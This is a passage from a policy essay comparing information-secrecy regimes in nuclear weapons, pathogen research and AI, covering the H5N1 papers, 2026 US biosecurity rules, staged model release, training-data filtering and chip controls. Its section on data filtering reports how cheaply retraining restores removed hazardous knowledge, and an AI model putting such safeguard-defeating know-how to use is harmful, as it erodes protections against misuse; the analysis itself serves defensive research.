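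A decision to withhold information can also be reversed later, unlike a decision to publish it. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* firmly opposed secrecy, yet in the 1950s it held back information about the hydrogen bomb that it could still publish later.

Aschenbrenner's own figures allow a rough estimate of the value of a short-lived AI secret. If efficiency improves threefold a year, six months of exclusive insights are equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute (the square root of three). That could matter a great deal if the six months fall at a dangerous moment. But he also accepted that secrecy might slow research to 90 per cent of its usual speed. A developer would then lose about five weeks of progress a year, and after five years it would have lost the six months it gained. On these numbers, secrecy helps most when it is brief, so somebody has to end it. The scientists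 who ran wartime nuclear secrecy also expected its harshest rules to be temporary.

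## The case for selective disclosure on the biological model

Supporters of selective disclosure would judge each piece of work separately instead of classifying a whole field. A reviewer assesses the work early, ideally before the experiment, and decides who should receive which details. Biologists have probably thought about selective disclosure more than anyone else.

### Who might use a finding

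Lewis and colleagues object to treating the problem as a single scale from openness to secrecy, partly because the danger of a finding depends on who might misuse it. If a finding is easy to make and the only likely misusers are a few highly capable states, they probably know it already or soon will, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. Publishing the same finding is riskier if the likely misusers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it alone. By this reasoning, hiding an AI insight from China is worthwhile only if Chinese researchers would be slow to find it themselves.

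"Information Hazards in Biotechnology" recommends predicting whether work will produce hazardous information before it is done, estimating how much the information would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. If a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece hardest to discover deserves the most protection. Reviewers who are unsure how dangerous information is should lean towards caution, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

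They suggest options between full publication and silence, such as checking the identity of people who ask for details or leaving a possible misuse for readers to infer. They also mention writing in professional jargon, but this seems a weak barrier now that a chatbot can explain it.

Withholding information can also cause problems. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and a journal let them publish without its genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence left few laboratories able to work on a treatment and made the report harder to check. When other laboratories received the strain, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was a new type and that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it.

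### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. That year, two teams reported altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted his to *Nature*. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press played up the remark.

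American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both manuscripts. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011, all 23 members voted to ask the journals to remove key details and give them only to researchers who needed them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The journals agreed, but *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for supplying the details to "all those responsible scientists who request it".

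The board's main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the security risk outweighed the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds. Opponents of publication thought the sequences would make it much easier to create a damaging flu strain. Some of them, including the microbiologist Richard Ebright, thought nobody should have done the experiments. Defenders replied that all the mutations already existed in natural bird flu viruses, though not together in one strain, and that health officials needed to know which ones to watch for.

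Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the bad actors. Publishing the details of flu research helps terrorists, but withholding them makes the natural virus harder to track. No level of openness was safe against both threats, which is a good reason to send the details only to flu monitors.

That was the board's plan, and it failed within months. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva produced a letter from 22 scientists and health officials calling for full publication. The American government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts. In March the board unanimously recommended publishing one in full and voted 12 to 6 to publish the other. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

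The board's consensus was that the revised papers showed the work to be less dangerous than it had seemed. But one member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that redaction had also proved unworkable, because no good international mechanism existed for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. Part of the difficulty, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, was that one laboratory was Dutch and one journal was international, so nobody had both the authority and the will to decide who should get the full text.

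American policy did not allow for a partly secret paper either. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government either leaves fundamental research open or classifies it, with "nothing in between", in the words of *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. Classification was impractical because the teams had done the work in ordinary laboratories. The Dutch government tried export controls instead.

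The episode is fair evidence that redaction fails when nobody has arranged for it in advance, but weaker evidence that it can't work. By the time the board voted, Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference, and everyone knew from the public row which two papers mattered.

Still, the later record isn't encouraging. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, another bird flu strain and horsepox, and in each case the reviewers eventually favoured publication. These cases are famous, though, and papers that are quietly trimmed seldom attract attention. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several occasions on which editors persuaded researchers to remove or change details. Few journals were prepared to do this systematically. Of 155 that answered a survey Holtcamp describes, only 7.7 per cent had a written policy on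 dual-use manuscripts. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* now proposes secure platforms, which the board lacked in 2012, to give genuine researchers access to high-risk data and record who viewed what.

### Moving the review before the experiment

The American government responded by intervening earlier. A March 2012 policy required funding agencies to look for projects that combined any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins with any of seven worrying effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. If a project carried too much risk, officials could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or refuse to fund it. Such screening need not overwhelm reviewers. In one exercise Holtcamp cites, they screened 3,444 annual research summaries and initially flagged 2.9 per cent.

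Epstein traces how the rules then changed. In 2013 the health department added a condition that researchers could create a more transmissible H5N1 virus only if it might also arise naturally. Otherwise the laboratory would be the most likely source of any outbreak. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. It introduced a broader review process in 2017 and another in 2024, which Epstein criticises for dropping the 2013 condition.

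The 2024 policy barely took effect. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had planned to apply it from 6 May 2025, according to a notice it later rescinded (NIH, 2025). That same week, the president signed an order demanding stricter rules. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH had ended support for the affected projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest. The White House had promised new restrictions within a few months (Reason, 2025), but they took more than fourteen months.

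*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. It keeps seven outcomes much like those in the 2012 policy but drops the list of 15 agents, so the ban can apply to work on any pathogen if the consequences for society could be serious. Those consequences can include an information hazard, so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it.

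A scientist applying for funding must now state in writing whether the project might fall under the ban, and the university must certify the answer. If it might, a university committee of at least five experts helps assess the risks and change the experiment to avoid the banned outcomes. A single federal review body, independent of the project, then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared harmless. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

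The provisions on publication are much weaker. A funded project may come with conditions on sharing information, but journal editors merely "could consider" reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly. American officials have largely stopped trying to decide who receives which details of a dangerous result, and now concentrate on which experiments the government will fund. Anyone who recommends the biological model for AI should say whether they mean restricting who receives dangerous details or restricting which experiments are funded.

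In late 2026 the new system is still unfinished. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue their guidance. Under NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects were to stay paused until the agency had its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed them as paused.

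Scientists disagree about whether the policy will help. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad categories could stop research needed to fight future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for spending on safe facilities and training instead. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the wording in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

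The policy also exempts purely computational biology unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Researchers can use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer, but the rules apply once they propose to make one. A White House group will monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

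### Releasing AI models in stages

AI developers have also practiced selective disclosure. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news articles, and held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months, watching for harm in between, an approach that became known as staged release. OpenAI released the full model in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates had published their own reconstruction of it. GPT-2 looks harmless today, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a delay would have helped with a dangerous model.

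With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and let approved users send requests to the model, an arrangement called structured access. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access further with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems.

Structured access solves a problem that the biosecurity board could not, which is how to keep control of information after sharing it. A flu laboratory that received the missing details in 2012 could have given copies to anyone, and nobody could have taken them back. A company that hosts a model can check who its users are, record what they ask and close an account. Selective disclosure should therefore be easier in this respect for AI models than for pathogens, as long as nobody steals or publishes the weights.

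Selective disclosure is much less useful for AI research. A company can let a vetted outsider use a model without revealing how it trained the model, but if it explains a new training method to fifty vetted outsiders, all fifty will know it permanently. An algorithmic insight is much more like the details of the bird flu research than like a hosted model. Companies keep many of their methods secret, but usually no outside body reviews which ones they publish.

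Review also tends to come late. The White House's unpublished framework applies shortly before release, when the weights already exist and could be stolen. Earlier review would be harder than it is in biology. A virologist who wants to make a virus more transmissible has to describe that aim in the grant application, whereas a developer training a larger model may not know what it will be able to do until it is finished. Reviewers could more easily judge a proposal for a particular technique, but they would have to see it before the researchers started talking about it.

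The most serious objection to copying biology is that its rules are enforced mainly through research funding. American biosecurity officials have power over laboratories mainly because they pay for the research, and universities set up committees because their funding depends on it. Frontier AI companies spend money from investors and customers, so they have no federal grant to lose and no funder that requires a review committee. Biology has the same gap. Epstein notes that covering privately funded pathogen work would take new regulations or a new law, and the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The gap leaves out only part of the field in biology, but it would leave out most frontier AI research.

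The White House framework is voluntary, though the government has other ways to pressure AI companies, such as the export controls it briefly imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

An AI company could easily set up an internal review committee like a university's, but it would be harder to give anyone above that committee the power to refuse approval. In its 2013 rules for H5N1 research, the health department put the final review above the agency funding the work, because a funder may favor its own projects. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a much stronger reason than a funder to approve its release.

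## Whether the dangerous part can be separated from the useful part

People have to decide which information is dangerous before they can withhold it. This is easiest when the dangerous part is small and few people need it for anything else. Knowledge of warhead design comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. Much of biology does too, though some of it has proved unexpectedly dangerous. It is hard to say what information in AI would meet these conditions.

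### Warheads and power reactors

American officials draw the nuclear line with classification guides, which list topics and state whether each one is secret. The general rules behind the guides are federal regulations, and eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* gives them as they stood in August 2026. (RD is Restricted Data, and the other abbreviations are related categories.)

An official deciding whether to classify new nuclear information starts from two lists, one of subjects presumed secret and one of subjects presumed open. The secret list includes detailed weapon designs and features of naval reactors that civilian reactors don't need. The open list includes basic science, civilian power reactors, and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material. Plutonium's properties at ordinary temperature and pressure are presumed open, but data on how it and other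 materials behave inside a nuclear explosion are presumed secret if they are useful mainly for weapons.

Officials can depart from these presumptions. They weigh, for example, whether experts already know the fact, whether it would help terrorists, and whether publishing it might contribute to economic growth. They can't classify information to restrain competition, or when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

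The division works fairly well because a power company doesn't need to know how a warhead works. By 2005 the U.S. government had declassified all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2005).

Civilian and weapons technology overlap at the plants that make the fuel. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and a country can use the same technology to make reactor fuel or, by taking it further, bomb material. The regulations therefore leave enrichment off the list of open civilian topics. Reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, is harder to classify. The technology is on the open list, but details of the "critical steps" in producing nuclear material are on the secret list,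 and separating plutonium could count as one of those steps. In 2005 the U.S. Department of Energy still treated details of chemical separation at its weapons-material reactors as sensitive. Those reactors used the same chain reaction as a power station, but their purpose was to turn uranium into plutonium with the neutrons rather than to produce heat.

### Pathogen lists and the mousepox experiment

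Biologists separate dangerous research from the rest with lists of organisms and lists of experiments. American laboratories have to register before they can hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", including any that would show how to make a vaccine ineffective. The 2012 federal policy required extra review only for projects that matched both kinds of list.

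An experiment published in 2001 shows how such lists can miss a hazard. Australian researchers looking for a way to control the country's mouse plagues gave the mousepox virus a gene that influences the immune system. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the altered virus killed all the ordinary mice, including vaccinated ones, and 60 per cent of mice with genetic resistance to the disease. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and Lewis and colleagues describe the fear that the same change might let a reintroduced smallpox virus escape the vaccine.

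The 2012 list of agents included smallpox but not mousepox, so the policy would not have caught this experiment. The 2026 policy applies to any pathogen, so it would be more likely to catch it. Even so, the application described a pest-control project, and a reviewer would have had to predict a result that the researchers were not looking for.

Deciding whether to publish was also difficult, because the warning and the hazard were the same fact. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, largely because another group might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous the result could be. Later that year someone posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists, killing five people, and dual-use biology became a serious subject for policymakers.

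Most biology is nothing like this, however, as the small share of projects flagged in the exercise Holtcamp cites suggests.

### One training run, many abilities

A developer has much less choice about what an AI model learns. In pre-training, a single network learns to predict text on every subject in its data, using the same weights for all of them. A model that is good at programming has learned to read code, work out what it does in unusual conditions and notice where that differs from what the programmer intended. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require those skills.

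Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train the model to be so good at hacking. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model much better at repairing software.

The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests instead that the jump came mostly from explicit reinforcement learning. If so, hacking may be more separable than Anthropic implies, because a developer could leave that training out. This is only a suspicion, and Anthropic is in a better position to know what it trained the model to do.

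Anthropic has tried to separate software engineering ability from hacking ability. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with reducing the model's cyber capabilities in particular. Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering than its predecessor and worse at hacking than Mythos Preview. But it was also less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so its weaker hacking doesn't show whether the experiment worked. Anthropic still added safeguards to block high-risk requests.

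Drug design has the same problem. Chemists have to predict whether a drug will poison the patient, and a model that can identify toxic compounds in order to reject them can also identify them for someone who wants them. At the launch of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had helped its protein specialists speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. In the company's tests, the model also did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained it for that task. Anthropic warned that the same ability could help malicious users design dangerous viruses.

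Anthropic sold one model as two products instead of removing such abilities. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts at distillation, and an older model answers those instead. Mythos 5, which has some of these safeguards removed, went to selected organisations. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) calls "two configurations" of one model.

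Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions, so the separation worked for most people. It worked badly for biologists and chemists because the older model took over most requests in their subjects, including harmless ones. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. Nuclear officials would face a similar problem if the only way to protect warhead designs were to classify most of physics.

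### Result, product and hazard

The dangerous part of AI research is also hard to separate from the useful part because a trained model is at once the research result, the commercial product and the hazard. In nuclear and biological research, these are usually separate. A physicist publishes a paper, a power company sells electricity, and the military stores the warhead. The Department of Energy can keep every warhead design secret without the power company losing any customers. Similarly, a company can sell a flu vaccine without selling a dangerous flu virus.

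A government or company that withholds a dangerous AI model also withholds the product that customers pay for. This happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models and Anthropic suspended both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the version with extra safeguards. Developers need income from their models to recover the cost of training them. A rule like the nuclear one against using secrecy to restrain competition would be very hard to apply to AI, because withholding a model nearly always affects competition.

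Selling access to a model instead of releasing its weights reduces the problem, because the developer keeps control of the filters. Users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so developers who want to withhold the dangerous part have to leave it out of the model.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge in a model. Developers usually train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse dangerous questions, but a few hundred steps of further training can undo this. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

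Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a program searched the documents for terms associated with dangerous biology and flagged any document containing at least two. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless, so only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

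To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the answers side by side. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability.

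The filtered models also resisted retraining over ten times as long as models with safeguards added afterwards. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, helped prevent this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both retrained and given a passage. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is somewhat reassuring for a model this small, but a much more capable one might explain the passage, correct the reader's mistakes and suggest what to do next. The experiment also can't rule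 out that a more capable model could work out missing facts from the ordinary biology it was allowed to learn.

They released their models but not the collection of documents they had removed. This was sensible, because a good filter gathers the dangerous material in one place, which makes it easier to find for anyone who wants it.

### How long the filter lasts

Later experiments made the filter more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent fraction was only about a thirtieth. The effect of token filtering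 grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than the ones they trained. The filtered models were slightly worse at biology but no worse at more distant subjects.

The weak point of data filtering is its durability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with viral proteins filtered out. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, though most of the loss was in a single family of viruses. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of chip time. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100.

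Both figures assume that whoever does the retraining already has the right data. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting it could be the real obstacle, and note that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. This is a fair point about knowledge that only experts have, but it is less convincing for material that a developer filtered out of ordinary web pages, because somebody else can collect the same pages.

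*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reported a stronger method, which suppresses a subject during training as well as filtering it. A one-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much retraining text to recover its medical knowledge as a model with filtering alone. If the same ratio applied to the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*, undoing it might cost one or two thousand dollars in chip time, which would put off a casual user but not an organised group.

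### Which AI hazards can be separated

Detailed scientific facts are the best candidates for separation, especially if they appear in few documents and most users never need them. A developer can keep much of this material out of a model without greatly weakening its other abilities. The protection should last longer in a hosted model, since customers can't freely retrain weights they don't have. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could then supply the missing knowledge to trusted users when they need it. This selective disclosure would make the model's ability to use supplied information an advantage.

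Individual discoveries can also be withheld. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99 per cent of the software flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, and Carlini and colleagues published no details of those. The ability to find flaws is harder to withhold because it depends so heavily on programming skill. Unless the sceptics are right about how Mythos Preview acquired this ability, a developer would have to give up much of a valuable product to remove it.

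Filtering also does little to control how a model behaves. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because producing abuse, or agreeing to a harmful request, doesn't require precise knowledge.

Algorithmic insights are probably the hardest to divide, because a better training method helps with nearly everything a model does and has no separate dangerous part to remove. A classification guide for AI research could list particular experiments in biology or hacking as secret, much as nuclear guides list warhead designs. But officials would have to either leave a general training method entirely open or restrict all of it.

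## Materials, laboratories and chips: what stands between knowledge and harm

Officials who can't separate dangerous ideas from useful ones may still be able to control something people need to act on the dangerous ones. A scarce input or step is a chokepoint if controlling it stops people who already have the knowledge. The claim that AI has no chokepoint is mostly true of running a finished model but mostly false of training a new frontier model. One argument for guarding AI research closely relies on this claim, because without a chokepoint the knowledge itself would have to stay secret.

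### Bomb material

The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is obtaining fissile material. To get it, a country has to mine, process and enrich uranium, or make plutonium in a reactor and reprocess the spent fuel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' overview *Fissile Materials Basics*.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep account of this material in civilian plants. They measure it in significant quantities. One significant quantity is the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of that isotope. The agency tries to inspect often enough to notice a missing significant quantity before anyone could turn it into bomb parts. It estimates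 that the conversion would take days for pure metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

People often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed to make a bomb, according to Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the bomb-maker and uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

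The current dispute with Iran is largely about such quantities. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the IAEA puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That contains at most 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities, consistent with the agency head's warning that it could be enough for ten bombs. Inspectors should verify such material every month, but they haven't been able to since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA believes Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, so Iranian scientists presumably know a good deal already, and the urgent question is where the uranium is.

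The world has plenty of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. The plutonium alone comes to about 71,000 significant quantities. Most of the highly enriched uranium is in weapons or available for them. States without nuclear weapons have only about 4 tonnes of it, all under international safeguards. So the material is scarce mainly for countries and groups without nuclear weapons, and only as long as its owners guard it. UCS notes that the IAEA has no legal authority over how countries protect their stocks from theft.

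### A bomb design from open sources

In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore asked two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using any secret information. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified records, has published what the government has released about the experiment.

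They had the open literature and the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's facial expression might have revealed that an idea was right. They also needed security clearances, since any weapon design they worked out would be Restricted Data from the start.

The work took about three person-years and ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967. According to Dobson, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

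The laboratory also estimated what it would cost a small country to make five to ten such weapons a year, and the main expense was the plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, very roughly $600 million in today's money, and running them would take several hundred people. A country that stole the finished design would have saved three person-years of design work but would still have to pay for the plants and staff.

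Nobody built the bomb, however, so the physicists never found out what would go wrong during construction. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have designed it, because these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on than blueprints.

The government still withholds most of the report. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the redactions but finds it hard to dispute that weapon designs deserve special protection. That seems right, because design secrecy matters most when material control has failed. A group that had stolen enough plutonium would still need a working design.

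### Laboratory skill and synthetic DNA

Biology has no equivalent of plutonium, but laboratory skill is a barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody, as far as anyone knows. The Soviet Union did develop biological weapons, but this took tens of thousands of people many years.

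These precedents are old, and the people involved had to learn from colleagues or from their own mistakes. A beginner can now ask an AI model, so the skill barrier may not stay as high as it was for Aum Shinrikyo.

DNA synthesis is a better place for a deliberate control. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to specification, so the supplier can check what it is making and for whom. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that in the mid-2000s private organisations developed screening software that synthesis companies could use voluntarily. Such software compares an order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins.

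American rules have relied on research funding. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes a framework that restricted where federally funded life scientists could buy synthetic DNA. In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and it takes full effect in October 2027.

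The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Federally funded researchers must buy DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and use software verified by a federal standards institute to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Benchtop machines that print DNA may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

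Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that don't screen. The gain-of-function policy has the same gap. NTI wants Congress to close the screening gap by combining two pending bills into one that covers every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may also spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

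Even advocates of screening expect it to miss some dangerous orders. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for 2030 of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. To compensate for the remaining gaps, they want to keep it unclear which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. A public list of careless suppliers would itself be an information hazard.

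### Chips as a chokepoint

Only a few companies can make the chips that frontier training needs. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Controls like these have a big advantage over classifying research, because the government doesn't have to decide which ideas are dangerous and researchers can go on publishing.

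Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the frontier's compute can keep up by using better techniques. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. A smaller company that learned all of a leader's techniques on the day the leader released a model would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. The leader can also adopt the smaller company's techniques, and a technique that helps both equally doesn't narrow the gap. Finding new techniques takes chips too, since developers use most of their compute for experiments. The essay tentatively concludes that a tenfold gap is probably too large to close, even with distillation, which might narrow it severalfold.

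The point about borrowing techniques back is weaker if the smaller company has no secrets worth taking. By Aschenbrenner's figures, about two years of leaked insights would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Chip controls therefore work better when the leading companies also keep some of their methods secret.

Chips are much harder to track than the enriched uranium to which Hendrycks and colleagues compare them. Data centres use hundreds of thousands of them for ordinary commercial work, and there is no equivalent of the IAEA to count them. Epoch AI mentions that Chinese companies could get more compute by smuggling chips or by renting them through the cloud. There is no comparable rental market for plutonium.

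### How much of the frontier is scale

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much compute matters compared with technique. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with the compute used to train each one and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

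log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures techniques that the whole field shares, the developer term captures a company's own methods, or "secret sauce", and the remainder covers what is specific to one model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69. Improvements in technique can also be expressed as compute. The period term was 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for those from the first, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

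The top score rose from 30 to 85 per cent between the first period and the last, while the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. The 7.5-fold gain from shared technique is small by comparison. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to scale.

Technique matters much more away from the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only about a third of the variation in scores. Small developers would have needed about 60 times as much compute as the most efficient developer to get the same results, and even models from the same company differed about 40-fold in efficiency.

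If this is right, a rival with all the ideas and few chips would stay well behind the frontier, and controlling chips would do more than controlling ideas to keep it there. But there are reasons to doubt that the figure of 80 to 90 per cent still holds. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten of them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, although it was still the largest factor. Their estimate of the advantage OpenAI gets from its own secret techniques is also too imprecise to rule out either no advantage or a very large one.

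The compute figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates, and one looks odd beside more recent information. The study puts GPT-4.5, its top model, at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is about forty times the reported ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high, or Anthropic's largest models may be among the exceptions to that ceiling. But if both figures are about right, better technique accounts for much of the recent progress at the frontier, and keeping ideas secret matters more than the study implies.

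### Why the chip barrier gets lower

Chip controls are weaker against anyone who needs only older capabilities. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, matching the performance of a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $1.6 million in four years (six halvings), even if chips get no cheaper.

A chip rule aimed at a fixed level of AI capability would have to lower its threshold every year, until it covered universities and small businesses with harmless projects. It would probably become too unpopular to enforce long before then. The IAEA doesn't have to keep lowering its figure for uranium-235, which has been 25 kilograms since 1980, according to an article that Moore quotes.

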